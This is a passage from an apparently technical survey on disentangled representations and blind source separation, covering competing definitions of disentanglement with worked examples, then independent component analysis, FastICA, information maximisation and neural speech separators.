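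A code is disentangled only with respect to a chosen way of writing a group as a product, and a group may have several. Take six hues in a circle: red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta. The group of steps around this circle is a direct product of a group with two elements and a group with three. (The group for a circle of four steps can't be split into smaller groups this way, although Higgins and colleagues suggest it can.) One subspace could encode whether the hue is in the set of red, green and blue, and another could encode which pair of opposite hues it belongs to. This code satisfies the definition, although few people would call these properties the factors of hue. Higgins and colleagues leave open how to find the natural products.

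### Separate effects on the data

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, call the process that produces the data disentangled if no factor causes another. The factors may still be correlated because of a common cause. For example, colour and shape might be correlated in a set of printed objects because the printer can make some shapes only in certain colours.

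A code is robust if coordinates Z that represent a factor Gᵢ do not respond to interventions on any other factor Gⱼ:

E[Z | do(Gᵢ = a)] = E[Z | do(Gᵢ = a, Gⱼ = b)]

The symbol E denotes an average, and "do" means that someone sets the value from outside.

Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, need no interventions. They define factors by which parts of the data each one affects. In their strictest version, called Type D, two factors never affect the same number in the data. If each factor is a single quantity, this means that for every data coordinate xₖ

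(∂xₖ/∂zᵢ)(∂xₖ/∂zⱼ) = 0

The looser Type M lets factors affect some of the same pixels, as shadows and partly hidden objects do, as long as neither factor's set of affected pixels contains the other's. Matthes and colleagues also require that a factor can't be divided into smaller independent parts.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, add up the same products over all data coordinates and require only that the sum be zero:

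Σₖ (∂xₖ/∂zᵢ)(∂xₖ/∂zⱼ) = 0

*Functional orthogonality* means that small changes in two different factors move the data in perpendicular directions. Both papers add a technical condition on how factors act jointly and prove recovery theorems under further assumptions.

These conditions can select different factors for the same pictures. Suppose the pictures show a dark bar with slightly blurred edges on a light background. Moving the bar to the right darkens pixels at its right edge and lightens those at its left edge. Widening it darkens pixels at both edges. Position and width therefore affect the same pixels, which rules out Types D and M. But if the two changes are multiplied at each pixel, the products at one edge cancel those at the other, so position and width are functionally orthogonal.

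The positions of the left and right edges are another pair of factors for the same bar. Each edge affects its own pixels, so this pair satisfies Type D, and it is also functionally orthogonal. Simon and colleagues choose between such pairs by requiring that all combinations of factor values can occur. For example, a bar might be 1 to 2 centimetres wide at any position. Its width and position then combine freely, but its two edges do not, because the right edge is always within 2 centimetres of the left. In this case, Simon and colleagues' definition selects width and position, whereas Type D selects the edges.

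### Four test cases

The table shows which codes satisfy each definition in four cases.

| Case | Independent units | One coordinate per factor | Symmetry | Separate effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude and temperature | Altitude and adjusted temperature | Altitude and temperature | Either, depending on the transformations | Either, depending on the definition |
| Angle | One number with a jump | One number with a jump, or sine and cosine without compactness | Sine and cosine in the linear version | Sine and cosine in some versions |
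| Colour | Sometimes both systems | Whichever system supplies the factors | Either, depending on the subgroups | Red, green and blue for raw pixels |
| Resistor circuit | Temperature and current, if independent | Two or four coordinates | Two subspaces, in several ways | Two factors, in several ways |

### Altitude and temperature

Higher places tend to be colder by roughly one degree per hundred metres. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) uses the altitude and temperature of weather stations between 0 and 2,960 metres as an example of cause and effect. A balloon could lift a thermometer into colder air, but heating a place does not usually change its altitude. The two quantities are correlated, but each can differ while the other stays the same.

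Write A for altitude in metres and T for temperature in degrees Celsius. The obvious code is (A, T). It has one coordinate per factor, but its units are dependent. Independence favours a code with an *adjusted* temperature,

E = T + A/100

which is roughly the temperature the place would have at sea level. A station at 1,000 metres with a temperature of 2 °C has an adjusted temperature of 12 °C. If the remaining influences on temperature do not depend on altitude, (A, E) is a factorial code. (In the real data they partly do, because the mountains are in the south.) But E depends on both original factors. It also fails the conditional test of Almudévar and Ortega as a coordinate for temperature, because among places with the same temperature, a higher E means a higher altitude.

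No code can satisfy both definitions here. Suppose one coordinate is an invertible function of altitude alone, and the other is an invertible function of temperature alone. If the coordinates were independent, altitude and temperature would be too, because each can be computed from a different coordinate. But altitude and temperature are dependent. The same argument applies to any dependent factors.

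Forcing independence also causes a practical problem. Ridgeway (2016), in *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, points out that a model that treats facial hair and gender as independent will generate bearded women as often as bearded men. Similarly, a model that treated altitude and temperature as independent would generate too many warm mountain tops.

Causal researchers describe the same case differently. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) applies the word "disentangled" to a way of writing the joint distribution:

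P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A)

Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, P(A), but the physics that makes high places cold, P(T | A), is nearly the same in both. The opposite factorisation, P(T) P(A | T), has no part that carries over in this way. The mechanisms are independent in the sense that one can change without the other, although altitude and temperature remain dependent.

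The definitions based on separate effects disagree about this case. Suter and colleagues do not allow one factor to cause another, which rules out altitude and temperature as a pair. Altitude and adjusted temperature qualify if the other influences on temperature do not depend on altitude. Lifting the thermometer changes altitude and temperature but leaves adjusted temperature roughly the same, and a heater changes adjusted temperature but not altitude.

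Now suppose the data are photographs of an instrument panel with an altimeter and a thermometer. Each dial occupies its own pixels, so A and T satisfy Type D and functional orthogonality, however strongly they are correlated. A and E do not, because raising A while holding E fixed lowers T and so moves both dials, and changing E also moves the thermometer.

Either code can satisfy the symmetry definition, depending on the choice of transformations. If one transformation changes the altitude at a fixed temperature and the other changes the temperature at a fixed altitude, the code should be (A, T). If the first transformation instead lifts the thermometer, which also cools it, the code should be (A, E).

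### Angles

No single coordinate can represent a full turn continuously. If a continuous function h assigns a number to every direction, the difference h(θ) − h(θ + 180°) has the opposite sign after half a turn. It must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where h assigns the same number to two opposite directions.

One way to encode an angle is as a single number from 0° to 360°. This code is compact, and its unit can be independent of the units for other factors, but 359° and 1° get very different codes even though they are almost the same direction. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) has no such jump, which is why Ridgeway and Mozer use it to argue against compactness. However, the pair is not factorial, because the squares of its coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate determines the other up to its sign.

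The linear version of the symmetry definition favours the pair (cos θ, sin θ), because a turn by a fixed angle rotates the plane in which the pair lies, and a matrix can produce that rotation. Higgins and colleagues trained a network on their grid world, where an object that leaves on one side comes back on the other, so position is also a kind of angle. The network gave each factor roughly its own axis but placed the positions along a line, so the code did not represent the last position as next to the first.

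Suter and colleagues also allow a sine and a cosine to represent one factor, and Matthes and colleagues allow a factor to have several dimensions. Simon and colleagues assume that the factors fill a region of ordinary space without holes, so their version has to cut the circle somewhere.

### Colour

A screen describes colour by the strengths of red, green and blue light. Designers often prefer hue, saturation and brightness. Either system can be computed from the other, at least for colours that are not grey or black.

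Independence may not be enough to choose between the red-green-blue code and the hue-saturation-brightness code. Brightness here is the strength of the strongest channel, and saturation is 1 minus the ratio of the weakest channel to the strongest. Hue depends on the order of the channels and on how far the middle one lies between the other two. Suppose that red, green and blue are independent and each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Given the strongest channel, the other two are uniform between 0 and that value, so their sizes relative to it are independent of brightness. Given the weakest as well, the middle one is uniform between the two, so hue is independent of saturation and brightness. Both codes are therefore factorial, even though a full turn of the colour circle usually changes more than one channel.

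A definition that requires one coordinate per factor does not help either, because it takes the list of factors as given. Under the symmetry definition, either system is disentangled if all changes of colour belong to one subgroup. If hue and brightness have separate subgroups, the red-green-blue code is not disentangled, because a change in brightness rescales all three of its coordinates.

When the data are raw pixel values, functional orthogonality favours red, green and blue over hue, saturation and brightness, because red, green and blue each change only their own channel. For a half-saturated red at full brightness, with channel values (1, ½, ½), raising brightness changes the channels at rates (1, ½, ½), and raising saturation changes them at rates (0, −1, −1). The products of these rates add up to −1 rather than 0, so brightness and saturation are not orthogonal. If the image file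 stored hue, saturation and brightness instead, the same test would favour those three, so the result depends on how the camera or file records colour.

### The resistor circuit

Joshi and colleagues' circuit has four quantities that one can measure: the room temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀))

V = IR

R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the resistance depends on temperature. Four quantities with two constraints leave two *degrees of freedom*, so only two can vary freely. For example, T and I determine R and V.

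The code (T, I) is factorial if temperature and current vary independently, but not if the thermostat makes them dependent. Adding a unit for voltage makes the code redundant in either case, because a good enough predictor could compute the voltage from temperature and current.

If a disentangled code must have one coordinate per factor, which codes qualify depends on whether there are two factors or four. The code (T, R, I, V) has a coordinate for each of the four quantities, and every coordinate passes the conditional test because it gives no further information once its own quantity is known. But the code fails the older requirement that each factor can change while the others stay the same, because the voltage can't change unless the current or the resistance does.

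The other definitions limit the circuit to two factors but don't always determine which two. Under the symmetry definition, one could use transformations that change temperature at a fixed current and current at a fixed temperature, or use voltage in place of current, which would give the code (T, V). Under the definition based on interventions, the choice depends on the power supply, because voltage is an effect of current and resistance when the supply sets the current, and current is the effect when the supply sets the voltage.

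Suppose the data are the readings of an ammeter, a voltmeter and a thermometer. While a current flows, T affects the thermometer and the voltmeter, and I affects the ammeter and the voltmeter. Type D and functional orthogonality fail because both factors affect the voltmeter, but Type M holds because each factor also affects an instrument that the other does not. With T and V as the factors, the ammeter becomes the shared instrument, and the results are the same.

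### Whether factors depend on the description

Simon and colleagues argue that learning factors without labels makes sense only if something about the data, independent of people, makes them factors. Higgins and colleagues likewise assume that the structure of the world determines a natural way to split the transformations, as when gravity distinguishes vertical from horizontal movement. They suggest that an agent could discover this split by acting. *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world* (2018) similarly uses what an agent can control as a guide to the factors.

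Altitude and temperature provide good evidence for this view. The distribution of temperature given altitude, P(T | A), carries over from Austria to Switzerland, but the distribution of altitude given temperature, P(A | T), does not, regardless of which variables we call factors. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* generalizes this to the hypothesis that small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few causal mechanisms. If so, observing what changes together could reveal much about the factors.

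Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description for the circuit depends on the task, and that nobody can determine it from the code alone. According to *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, how finely to divide the variables also depends on the task and on the available interventions. Similarly, Higgins and colleagues point out that a code that mixes horizontal and vertical position is entangled if these count as two factors but disentangled if position counts as one, and that some tasks need position only as a single factor.

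Ridgeway gives an example in which two tasks need opposite choices. Suppose a person nearly always wears the same style of glasses. A program that generates typical pictures of this person should treat the glasses as part of the person's identity. A program that checks faces for a secure building should keep the glasses and the identity separate, or it may admit an impostor with the same glasses.

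I think the circuit shows how far each side is right.

A resistor has two degrees of freedom however it is described, and its voltage can't change while its current and resistance stay the same. These are facts about the world. But nothing in the resistor itself determines whether current or voltage should be the second factor alongside resistance. That choice depends on the power supply, or on what someone wants to do with the circuit.

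Simon and colleagues' definition does not remove this dependence, because it relies on how an instrument records the data, as the example of colour shows. Calling a code disentangled therefore means little without specifying the factors, transformations or measurements involved. For example, a test that counts four factors in the circuit would mark the code (T, I) as missing two, although T and I determine those two exactly.

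## Blind source separation and the cocktail party problem

When several people talk in a room, the factors are clearly their individual voices, but these are hard to recover from recordings in which they overlap.

### Cherry's question

Arons (1992) traces early work on this problem to the early 1950s, when air traffic controllers heard many pilots over a single loudspeaker and struggled to follow any one of them. Cherry (1953), in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, named it the cocktail party problem. He asked how we recognise what one person is saying while others are speaking, and on what logical basis one could design a machine to do the same.

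Cherry listed several cues that might help a listener. The voices come from different directions, the listener can see lips and gestures, and speakers differ in pitch, speed and accent. Some words are also more likely than others to follow the words before them. To study this last cue on its own, Cherry recorded two messages by the same speaker on one tape. Listeners could replay the tape as often as they liked while repeating one of the messages aloud. They found this very difficult and played some phrases 10 to 20 times, but they separated the messages almost entirely, even when the messages were adjacent paragraphs from the same book.

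Cherry then wrote speeches that consisted almost entirely of clichés, such as "we are on the brink of ruin". A listener could predict a whole cliché from its first word or two, but knowing one cliché was little help in predicting the next. Listeners picked out roughly equal numbers of clichés from both speeches and could not separate the two speeches.

In his best-known experiments, Cherry played a different message into each ear. Listeners could easily follow either one, but afterwards they could not report a single word of the other, or even say that it had changed from English to German. McDermott (2010) points out that these experiments are about attention, or how a listener selects one sound and ignores the rest. Blind source separation is a different task because it extracts the individual sounds from the mixture.

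Cherry's listeners used their knowledge of English to separate the mixed tape. Blind source separation relies instead on several microphones and on the voices being statistically independent.

### The linear model

In matrix notation, the two equations for the microphones become

x = As

The vector x contains the recordings at one instant, s contains the sources, and the matrix A contains the mixing weights. Both A and s are unknown. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that "blind" means knowing very little about the mixing and assuming little about the sources.

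The sources s are the factors (z in the general notation), the mixing function is g(s) = As, and the encoder is f(x) = Wx. Blind source separation of this kind is therefore disentangling with a linear mixing function. If there are as many microphones as voices and A is invertible, W = A⁻¹ recovers the sources exactly. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) is a method for finding a W that makes the outputs y = Wx as independent as possible.

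The matrix WA leads from the true sources to the outputs. As before, the best possible result is that WA only reorders and rescales the sources. In matrix form, for any P that reorders them or multiplies them by nonzero numbers,

As = (AP⁻¹)(Ps)

Researchers usually fix the scale by giving every source a variance of 1, but this does not determine the sign. In Hyvärinen and Oja's demonstration, the recovered signals are upside down, though a reversed sign rarely matters.

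### What correlations leave open

Suppose the two sources are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the mixing matrix is A = [[2, 3], [2, 1]], written row by row. The covariance matrix of the recordings is then

AAᵀ = [[13, 7], [7, 5]]

The recordings have variances 2² + 3² = 13 and 2² + 1² = 5, and the average of their product is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. That makes three measurable numbers for four unknown weights. A rival account with different sources u₁ and u₂ gives exactly the same covariance matrix:

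x₁ = √13 u₁

x₂ = (7u₁ + 4u₂)/√13

In this account, the first microphone picks up only one voice.

The missing piece of information is an angle. *Whitening* turns the recordings into signals that are uncorrelated and have variance 1. There are many ways to do this, and one of them is

v₁ = x₂/√5

v₂ = (5x₁ − 7x₂)/(4√5)

Anyone who has measured the covariance matrix can compute these signals. Writing them in terms of the sources, which the listener can't do, gives

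v₁ = (2s₁ + s₂)/√5

v₂ = (−s₁ + 2s₂)/√5

The whitened signals are the sources rotated by about 26.6°. Any further rotation would leave them uncorrelated with variance 1, so the correlations can't be used to find the angle that recovers the sources. For n sources, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, or from 100 to 45 for ten sources. Hyvärinen and Oja describe this as solving half of the problem.

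Principal component analysis, a common method for summarising data, has the same limitation. Comon (1994) notes in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* that it can impose independence only up to the second order, meaning through correlations, and therefore yields directions at right angles to each other. The columns of A here, (2, 2) and (3, 1), are not at right angles, so principal component analysis cannot find them. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle explain in *An introduction to independent component analysis* that requiring statistical independence removes the freedom to rotate.

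### Gaussian sources and Comon's theorem

Independence removes this freedom only if the sources are not Gaussian, that is, if they do not follow bell curves. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

The joint density of independent Gaussian sources with zero mean and equal variance depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotation doesn't change it. With such sources, u₁ and u₂ in the rival account would also be independent, and that account would fit the recordings as well as the true one, however much data were collected.

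Comon proved that for linear mixtures this is the only obstacle. His theorem assumes that the sources are mutually independent and nonconstant, that at most one is Gaussian, and that A is invertible. Under these conditions, the outputs of an invertible W are independent only if WA at most reorders and rescales the sources.

The proof rests on a result that Darmois and Skitovich published independently in 1953. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, work through the case of two sources. Write the outputs as

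y₁ = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂

y₂ = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂

By the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, if y₁ and y₂ are independent, any source that appears in both of them must be Gaussian (or constant). Independent outputs are also uncorrelated, so for sources with variance 1,

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 0

If s₁ appears in both outputs, a₁b₁ is not zero. Then a₂b₂ can't be zero either, so s₂ also appears in both. So the outputs can be independent but still mixed only if both sources are Gaussian.

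Pavan and Miranda point out that researchers had been separating signals by restoring independence since the 1980s, at first without a rigorous explanation of why it worked. The theorem provided one and also showed that making every pair of outputs independent is enough, even with many sources.

### Finding the angle

Now suppose the sources are the uniformly distributed voices from the earlier example, each with variance 1. When Hyvärinen and Oja plot the two recordings against each other, the points fill a parallelogram with edges in the directions (2, 2) and (3, 1), so one could read the columns of A off the plot. Whitening turns the parallelogram into a tilted square, leaving only the tilt to find. But plots of sources with other distributions may have no sharp edges, so a general method must measure something else.

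Hyvärinen and Oja derive one from the central limit theorem, which states that sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution. Even a sum of two is usually closer to Gaussian than either variable alone. The sources should therefore be the least Gaussian signals that one can make from the recordings. A simple measure is *kurtosis*, which for a signal y with mean 0 and variance 1 is

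kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

A Gaussian signal has a kurtosis of 0. Signals like speech, which are mostly near zero with occasional large values, have positive kurtosis, and signals with flat distributions have negative kurtosis. For the uniform sources, E[s⁴] = 9/5, so the kurtosis is 9/5 − 3 = −1.2.

To search for a source, combine the whitened signals at some angle α:

y = v₁ cos α + v₂ sin α

In terms of the sources, this is y = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ, with θ = α + 26.6°. The kurtosis of a sum of independent signals is the sum of their kurtoses, and multiplying a signal by c multiplies its kurtosis by c⁴. Therefore

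kurt(y) = −1.2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

The listener does not know θ, but can choose α and measure the kurtosis:

| Search angle α | Angle θ | Output y | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| −26.6° | 0° | s₁ | −1.20 |
| 0° | 26.6° | 0.89s₁ + 0.45s₂ | −0.82 |
| 18.4° | 45° | 0.71s₁ + 0.71s₂ | −0.60 |
| 45° | 71.6° | 0.32s₁ + 0.95s₂ | −0.98 |
| 63.4° | 90° | s₂ | −1.20 |

The kurtosis is closest to zero for an even mixture and furthest from zero at the two sources. In terms of the original recordings, the outputs at the two best angles are (3x₂ − x₁)/4 and (x₁ − x₂)/2. Substituting x₁ = 2s₁ + 3s₂ and x₂ = 2s₁ + s₂ confirms that these are s₁ and s₂.

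The same calculation shows why Comon's theorem allows one Gaussian source. If s₂ is Gaussian, its kurtosis is 0 and kurt(y) = kurt(s₁) cos⁴θ. This kurtosis is furthest from zero in the direction of s₁, and s₂ must then lie at a right angle to that direction. If both sources are Gaussian, the kurtosis is 0 at every angle.

Hyvärinen and Oja also give a more rigorous reason for looking for non-Gaussian signals. The *negentropy* of a signal is how far its entropy falls below that of a Gaussian signal with the same variance. For uncorrelated outputs with variance 1, the mutual information, which measures how much the outputs depend on each other, equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Making the outputs as non-Gaussian as possible, as measured by that sum, therefore makes them as independent as possible.

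Negentropy is hard to compute, and kurtosis is sensitive to outliers. In a recording of 1,000 samples, a single faulty value ten standard deviations from the mean adds 10⁴/1,000 = 10 to the average fourth power, far more than the difference between −0.6 and −1.2. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore recommend measures that grow more slowly than y⁴, such as the average of log cosh y compared with its value for a Gaussian signal.

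### FastICA

Trying every angle becomes impractical when there are many signals. Hyvärinen and Oja's *FastICA* algorithm finds one source at a time by adjusting a list of weights w for the whitened signals v:

1. Choose random weights w and scale them so that the vector has length 1.
2. Compute w⁺ = E[v g(wᵀv)] − E[g′(wᵀv)] w, replacing the expected values E with averages over the recording.
3. Divide w⁺ by its length to get the new w.
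4. If the new w does not point in the same direction as the old one, ignoring the sign, go back to step 2.

The function g is the derivative of the function that measures non-Gaussianity, up to a constant factor. Kurtosis gives g(u) = u³, and log cosh gives g(u) = tanh(u).

For the two uniform sources, with g(u) = u³, step 2 replaces the weights q₁ and q₂ in the current output q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ with −1.2q₁³ and −1.2q₂³. If the search starts at v₁, where the sources have weights in the ratio 2 to 1, the ratio is 8 to 1 after one update and 512 to 1 after two. The signs of the weights also flip with each update, which is harmless. The search would make no progress only if the weights started exactly equal, and any small difference between them would grow.

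To find another source, the algorithm runs again from a new starting point. After each update, it subtracts the part of w that points along the weight vectors it has already found, so it doesn't find the same source twice.

Hyvärinen and Oja describe how Vigário and colleagues applied FastICA to recordings from 122 magnetic sensors around a volunteer's head. The volunteer blinked, looked from side to side and bit down for up to 20 seconds, while a digital watch lay a metre away. FastICA found separate components for two sets of muscles, the eye movements, the blinks and the heartbeat. After some filtering, it also separated out the watch. Nobody knew the true signals, so the only check was whether the components looked like the disturbances the researchers expected. Magnetic fields reach all the sensors with practically no delay, which makes the linear model more realistic here than it is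 for sound in a room.

### Information maximisation

Bell and Sejnowski, in *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*, arrived at ICA by asking how a neural network can pass on as much information as possible. Their network first computes u = Wx + w₀, where w₀ contains one adjustable constant per unit. It then passes each number through an S-shaped function:

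yᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−uᵢ))

In a noise-free network, maximising the information that the outputs contain about the inputs amounts to maximising the entropy of the outputs. For a single unit with weight w, the change in the weight at each step is proportional to

1/w + x(1 − 2y)

The first term pushes w away from zero, because when w is very small, y is always close to 1/2 and carries little information about x. The second term keeps w from growing too large, which would make y nearly always close to 0 or 1 and also uninformative. Together, the two terms spread the outputs as evenly as possible between 0 and 1.

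With several units, the change in W is proportional to

(Wᵀ)⁻¹ + (1 − 2y)xᵀ

The inverse matrix becomes very large when two units have nearly the same weights, and this drives them apart. The method separates sources because the joint entropy of two outputs is

H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁, y₂)

The last term is their mutual information. Maximising the left side favours outputs that are each evenly spread and that share no information.

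Bell and Sejnowski tested the rule on five speech recordings from three people. They digitally mixed three seconds of each, sampled 8,000 times a second, using random weights between 0.2 and 4, which made every mixture incomprehensible. After about 500,000 training steps, each output consisted mainly of one voice. One output had a weight of −4.09 for one voice and weights no larger than 0.13 in magnitude for the other four. On average, 95% of each output came from a single source, and the rest was inaudible. The network separated the sources in every test with two to ten of them, whereas an earlier network by Hérault and Jutten never converged on the same data with more than two sources. Their longer paper, *An information-maximization approach to blind separation and blind deconvolution* (1995), also reports separating up to ten speakers.

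These results hold for recordings mixed by a computer, which followed the linear model exactly. Bell and Sejnowski warned that recordings from microphones in a room would differ.

The choice of S-shaped function is also an assumption about the sources. Hyvärinen and Oja explain that information maximisation is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a statistical model, if the slope of each unit's function matches the probability density of a source. The slope of Bell and Sejnowski's function corresponds to a distribution with a kurtosis of +1.2, so the function suits speech but not the uniform sources in the worked example. *Independent Component Analysis for Mixed Sub-Gaussian and Super-Gaussian Sources* (1997) extends the rule to both kinds of source, and reports separating mixtures of 20 sources, including speech, three uniform noise signals and a Gaussian one.

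### Using the order of the samples

None of these methods uses the order in which the samples arrive. Bell and Sejnowski trained their network on time points in random order, and shuffling a recording does not change its kurtosis. But most sounds are similar from one instant to the next, and this similarity can reveal the missing angle even if all the sources are Gaussian.

Suppose that each sample of s₁ has a correlation of 0.9 with the sample before it, that the corresponding correlation for s₂ is 0.4, and that the two sources are unrelated to each other at any delay. The mixing matrix and the whitened signals are the same as before. Multiplying each whitened signal by the previous sample of each, and averaging over time, gives the matrix

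[[0.8, −0.2], [−0.2, 0.5]]

An output at angle θ has a correlation with its own previous sample of

0.9 cos²θ + 0.4 sin²θ

This is greatest when the output is s₁ and smallest when it is s₂. The directions that maximize and minimize such a quantity are the eigenvectors of the matrix, which can be computed directly with standard linear algebra. Here they are (2, −1) and (1, 2), which give (2v₁ − v₂)/√5 = s₁ and (v₁ + 2v₂)/√5 = s₂.

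The calculation uses only correlations, so the shape of the distributions does not matter, but the sources must differ in how they correlate with their own past samples. If both had a correlation of 0.4 with their previous samples, the output's correlation would be 0.4 at every angle. A longer delay may still distinguish them, but if the correlations agree at all delays and the sources are Gaussian, the angle can't be recovered.

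Comon's theorem does not have this requirement because it does not use time structure. Pavan and Miranda describe this as a compromise, since models that include time structure are more precise but less general and mathematically harder.

### Less than full independence

Real sources are often not completely independent. In a lively conversation, for example, people may raise their voices together. The loudness of one voice then helps predict the loudness of another, but not whether the other sound wave is above or below zero at a given instant.

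Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, studied how far one can weaken the assumption. They call sources *pairwise mean independent* if knowing one source never changes the expected value of another:

E[sᵢ | sⱼ] = E[sᵢ] for every i ≠ j

The voices that grow loud together satisfy this condition, which is stronger than zero correlation but weaker than independence. The pair (y₁, y₂) made from two coin tosses, which takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), also satisfies it, because y₂ averages zero whatever y₁ is.

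Ribot and colleagues proved that pairwise mean independence is enough to recover the mixing matrix A, up to order and scale, if the sources are "sufficiently general". The sources meet this condition if at most one of them has an average cube of zero after centering, or if they all have different kurtoses. Ribot and colleagues also proved that if even one source is not mean independent of one other, A generally cannot be recovered from the averages of products that such methods use.

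The two uniform sources show why the conditions matter. Both sources are symmetric about zero, so their cubes average zero, and both have a kurtosis of −1.2. The mixtures (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also pairwise mean independent. Swapping the two source values gives an equally likely pair with the same sum and the opposite difference, so the difference averages zero whatever the sum is. A similar argument shows that the sum averages zero whatever the difference is. Mean independence therefore cannot distinguish the true sources from the even mixture at 45°, although full independence can.

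In simulations, Ribot and colleagues found that enforcing full independence can harm the estimates, while requiring only pairwise mean independence made recovery more stable. Their algorithm whitens the data and then searches for the rotation that comes closest to satisfying the weaker condition.

### What real rooms add

Sound takes time to travel. If one microphone is a metre further from a speaker than another, the voice arrives about 3 milliseconds later, which is 23 samples at Bell and Sejnowski's sampling rate. Echoes add further delayed copies. Each recording then depends on many past values of each voice:

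x(t) = A₀s(t) + A₁s(t − 1) + A₂s(t − 2) + …

A single matrix W cannot undo this. One remedy is to split the recordings into narrow frequency bands. Within a band, a short delay acts almost like multiplication by a constant, so ICA can separate each band. But ICA returns the sources in an arbitrary order that may differ between bands, so one output may combine the low frequencies of one voice with the high frequencies of another. *Independent vector analysis* addresses this by treating the bands of one voice as dependent parts of a single source. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Speech Separation*, note that this method still needs several microphones and statistical assumptions about the sources.

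Noise limits how accurately the sources can be recovered, even when the mixing weights are known. Suppose two microphones are so close together that they record 2s₁ + 3s₂ and 2s₁ + 2.9s₂. The difference between the recordings is only 0.1s₂, so recovering s₂ requires multiplying the difference by 10. If each microphone adds independent noise of variance σ², the recovered voice contains noise of variance 200σ².

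There may also be more speakers than microphones. With three voices and two microphones, A has no inverse. Even if all six weights are known, two equations cannot determine three amplitudes, so many combinations of voices would give the same recordings. With two voices and one microphone, if the recording is x = s₁ + s₂, any signal could be s₁, as long as s₂ is the remainder. The same problem can arise in neural networks that represent more factors than they have dimensions.

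### Separators trained on voices

Most current systems for separating speech work from a single recording, which they can do because they have learned what voices sound like. Their developers mix clean recordings of different speakers and train a neural network to recover the originals. The training usually penalises the difference between each output and the corresponding clean recording, often ignoring differences in overall volume.

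In the usual design, as Li and colleagues describe it, an *encoder* turns each short stretch of the recording into many numbers. In older systems these are the strengths of different frequencies, while newer ones such as Conv-TasNet learn their own features from the sound wave. A *separator* network then typically produces a *mask* for each speaker, specifying how much of each number belongs to that speaker. Multiplying the numbers by a speaker's mask keeps that voice and suppresses the rest, and a *decoder* turns the result back into sound.

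Training has the same ambiguity of order as ICA. If the network outputs both voices perfectly but in the opposite order to the clean recordings, a simple comparison counts this as a complete failure. *Permutation invariant training* compares the outputs with the clean voices in every possible order and uses the order with the smallest error. There are 2 orders for two speakers, 6 for three and 3,628,800 for ten, so Li and colleagues consider the method impractical beyond three or four speakers.

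*Deep clustering* avoids comparing orders. The network assigns a vector to every small patch of time and frequency, and training minimises

‖VVᵀ − YYᵀ‖²

V contains a vector for each patch, and Y records which speaker is loudest in each patch. Each entry of YYᵀ corresponds to a pair of patches and is 1 if the same speaker is loudest in both and 0 otherwise, so relabelling the speakers does not change YYᵀ. After training, patches from one voice should have similar vectors, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts them into groups. The user can choose the number of groups for each recording.

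When the number of speakers is unknown, a network can extract one voice, repeat the process on what remains, and stop when little is left. But errors accumulate with each round. Li and colleagues list changing numbers of speakers, noise and echoes as major remaining obstacles to practical use.

Other systems generate the separated sound instead of masking the mixture. *SAM Audio* (Shi, Tjandra and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from Meta that extracts whatever sound the user specifies with a text description, a region of a video or a stretch of time. The system starts from random noise and transforms it step by step into two tracks, the requested sound and everything else. Shi and colleagues chose this approach because several plausible sounds often fit the same mixture, but a conventional mask gives only one answer.

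Researchers still often describe separators that work from sound alone as blind. *RadarVox* (2026), which adds radar to help match voices to speakers, groups these sound-only separators under blind source separation, and Shi and colleagues use "blind" for separation without a prompt. But these systems are not blind in Hyvärinen and Oja's sense, because they learn detailed assumptions about the sources from example voices. According to Li and colleagues, networks that use permutation invariant training can still separate speakers who were not in their training data, and even generalise to other languages.

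Some training methods don't need clean voices as targets. In *mixture invariant training*, the network receives the sum of two mixtures and must split it into several tracks that can be regrouped into the original two mixtures. Li and colleagues report that this method tends to split sounds into too many parts and still needs some recordings of single speakers to train successfully. The network also learns regularities from its training sounds, so it is less blind than ICA, which can work from only the recordings it has to separate.

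A network can use knowledge of voices in place of the extra microphones, but this helps only if the voices differ in ways it has learned to recognise. *RadarVox* reports that similar speakers, overlapping frequencies, noise and echoes all make separation from sound alone harder. Cherry's tape of clichés is an extreme case, because both speeches were in the same voice and listeners could not use their knowledge of English to tell which cliché belonged to which speech.

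## Measuring whether the factors were recovered

Cherry could check his listeners' answers because he had written the speeches himself. The usual measures of recovery also require known answers, because they compare a code with the true factors. Researchers therefore mostly compute them on generated data, such as the pictures of shapes.

One example makes the measures easy to compare. Take two independent factors z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a code that rotates them by an angle θ:

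c₁ = z₁ cos θ + z₂ sin θ

c₂ = −z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

ICA would return this code if its search stopped θ short of the missing angle. At θ = 20°, c₁ is 0.94z₁ + 0.34z₂ and c₂ is −0.34z₁ + 0.94z₂. At 45°, each coordinate contains equal amounts of both factors.

### Correlation with the best match

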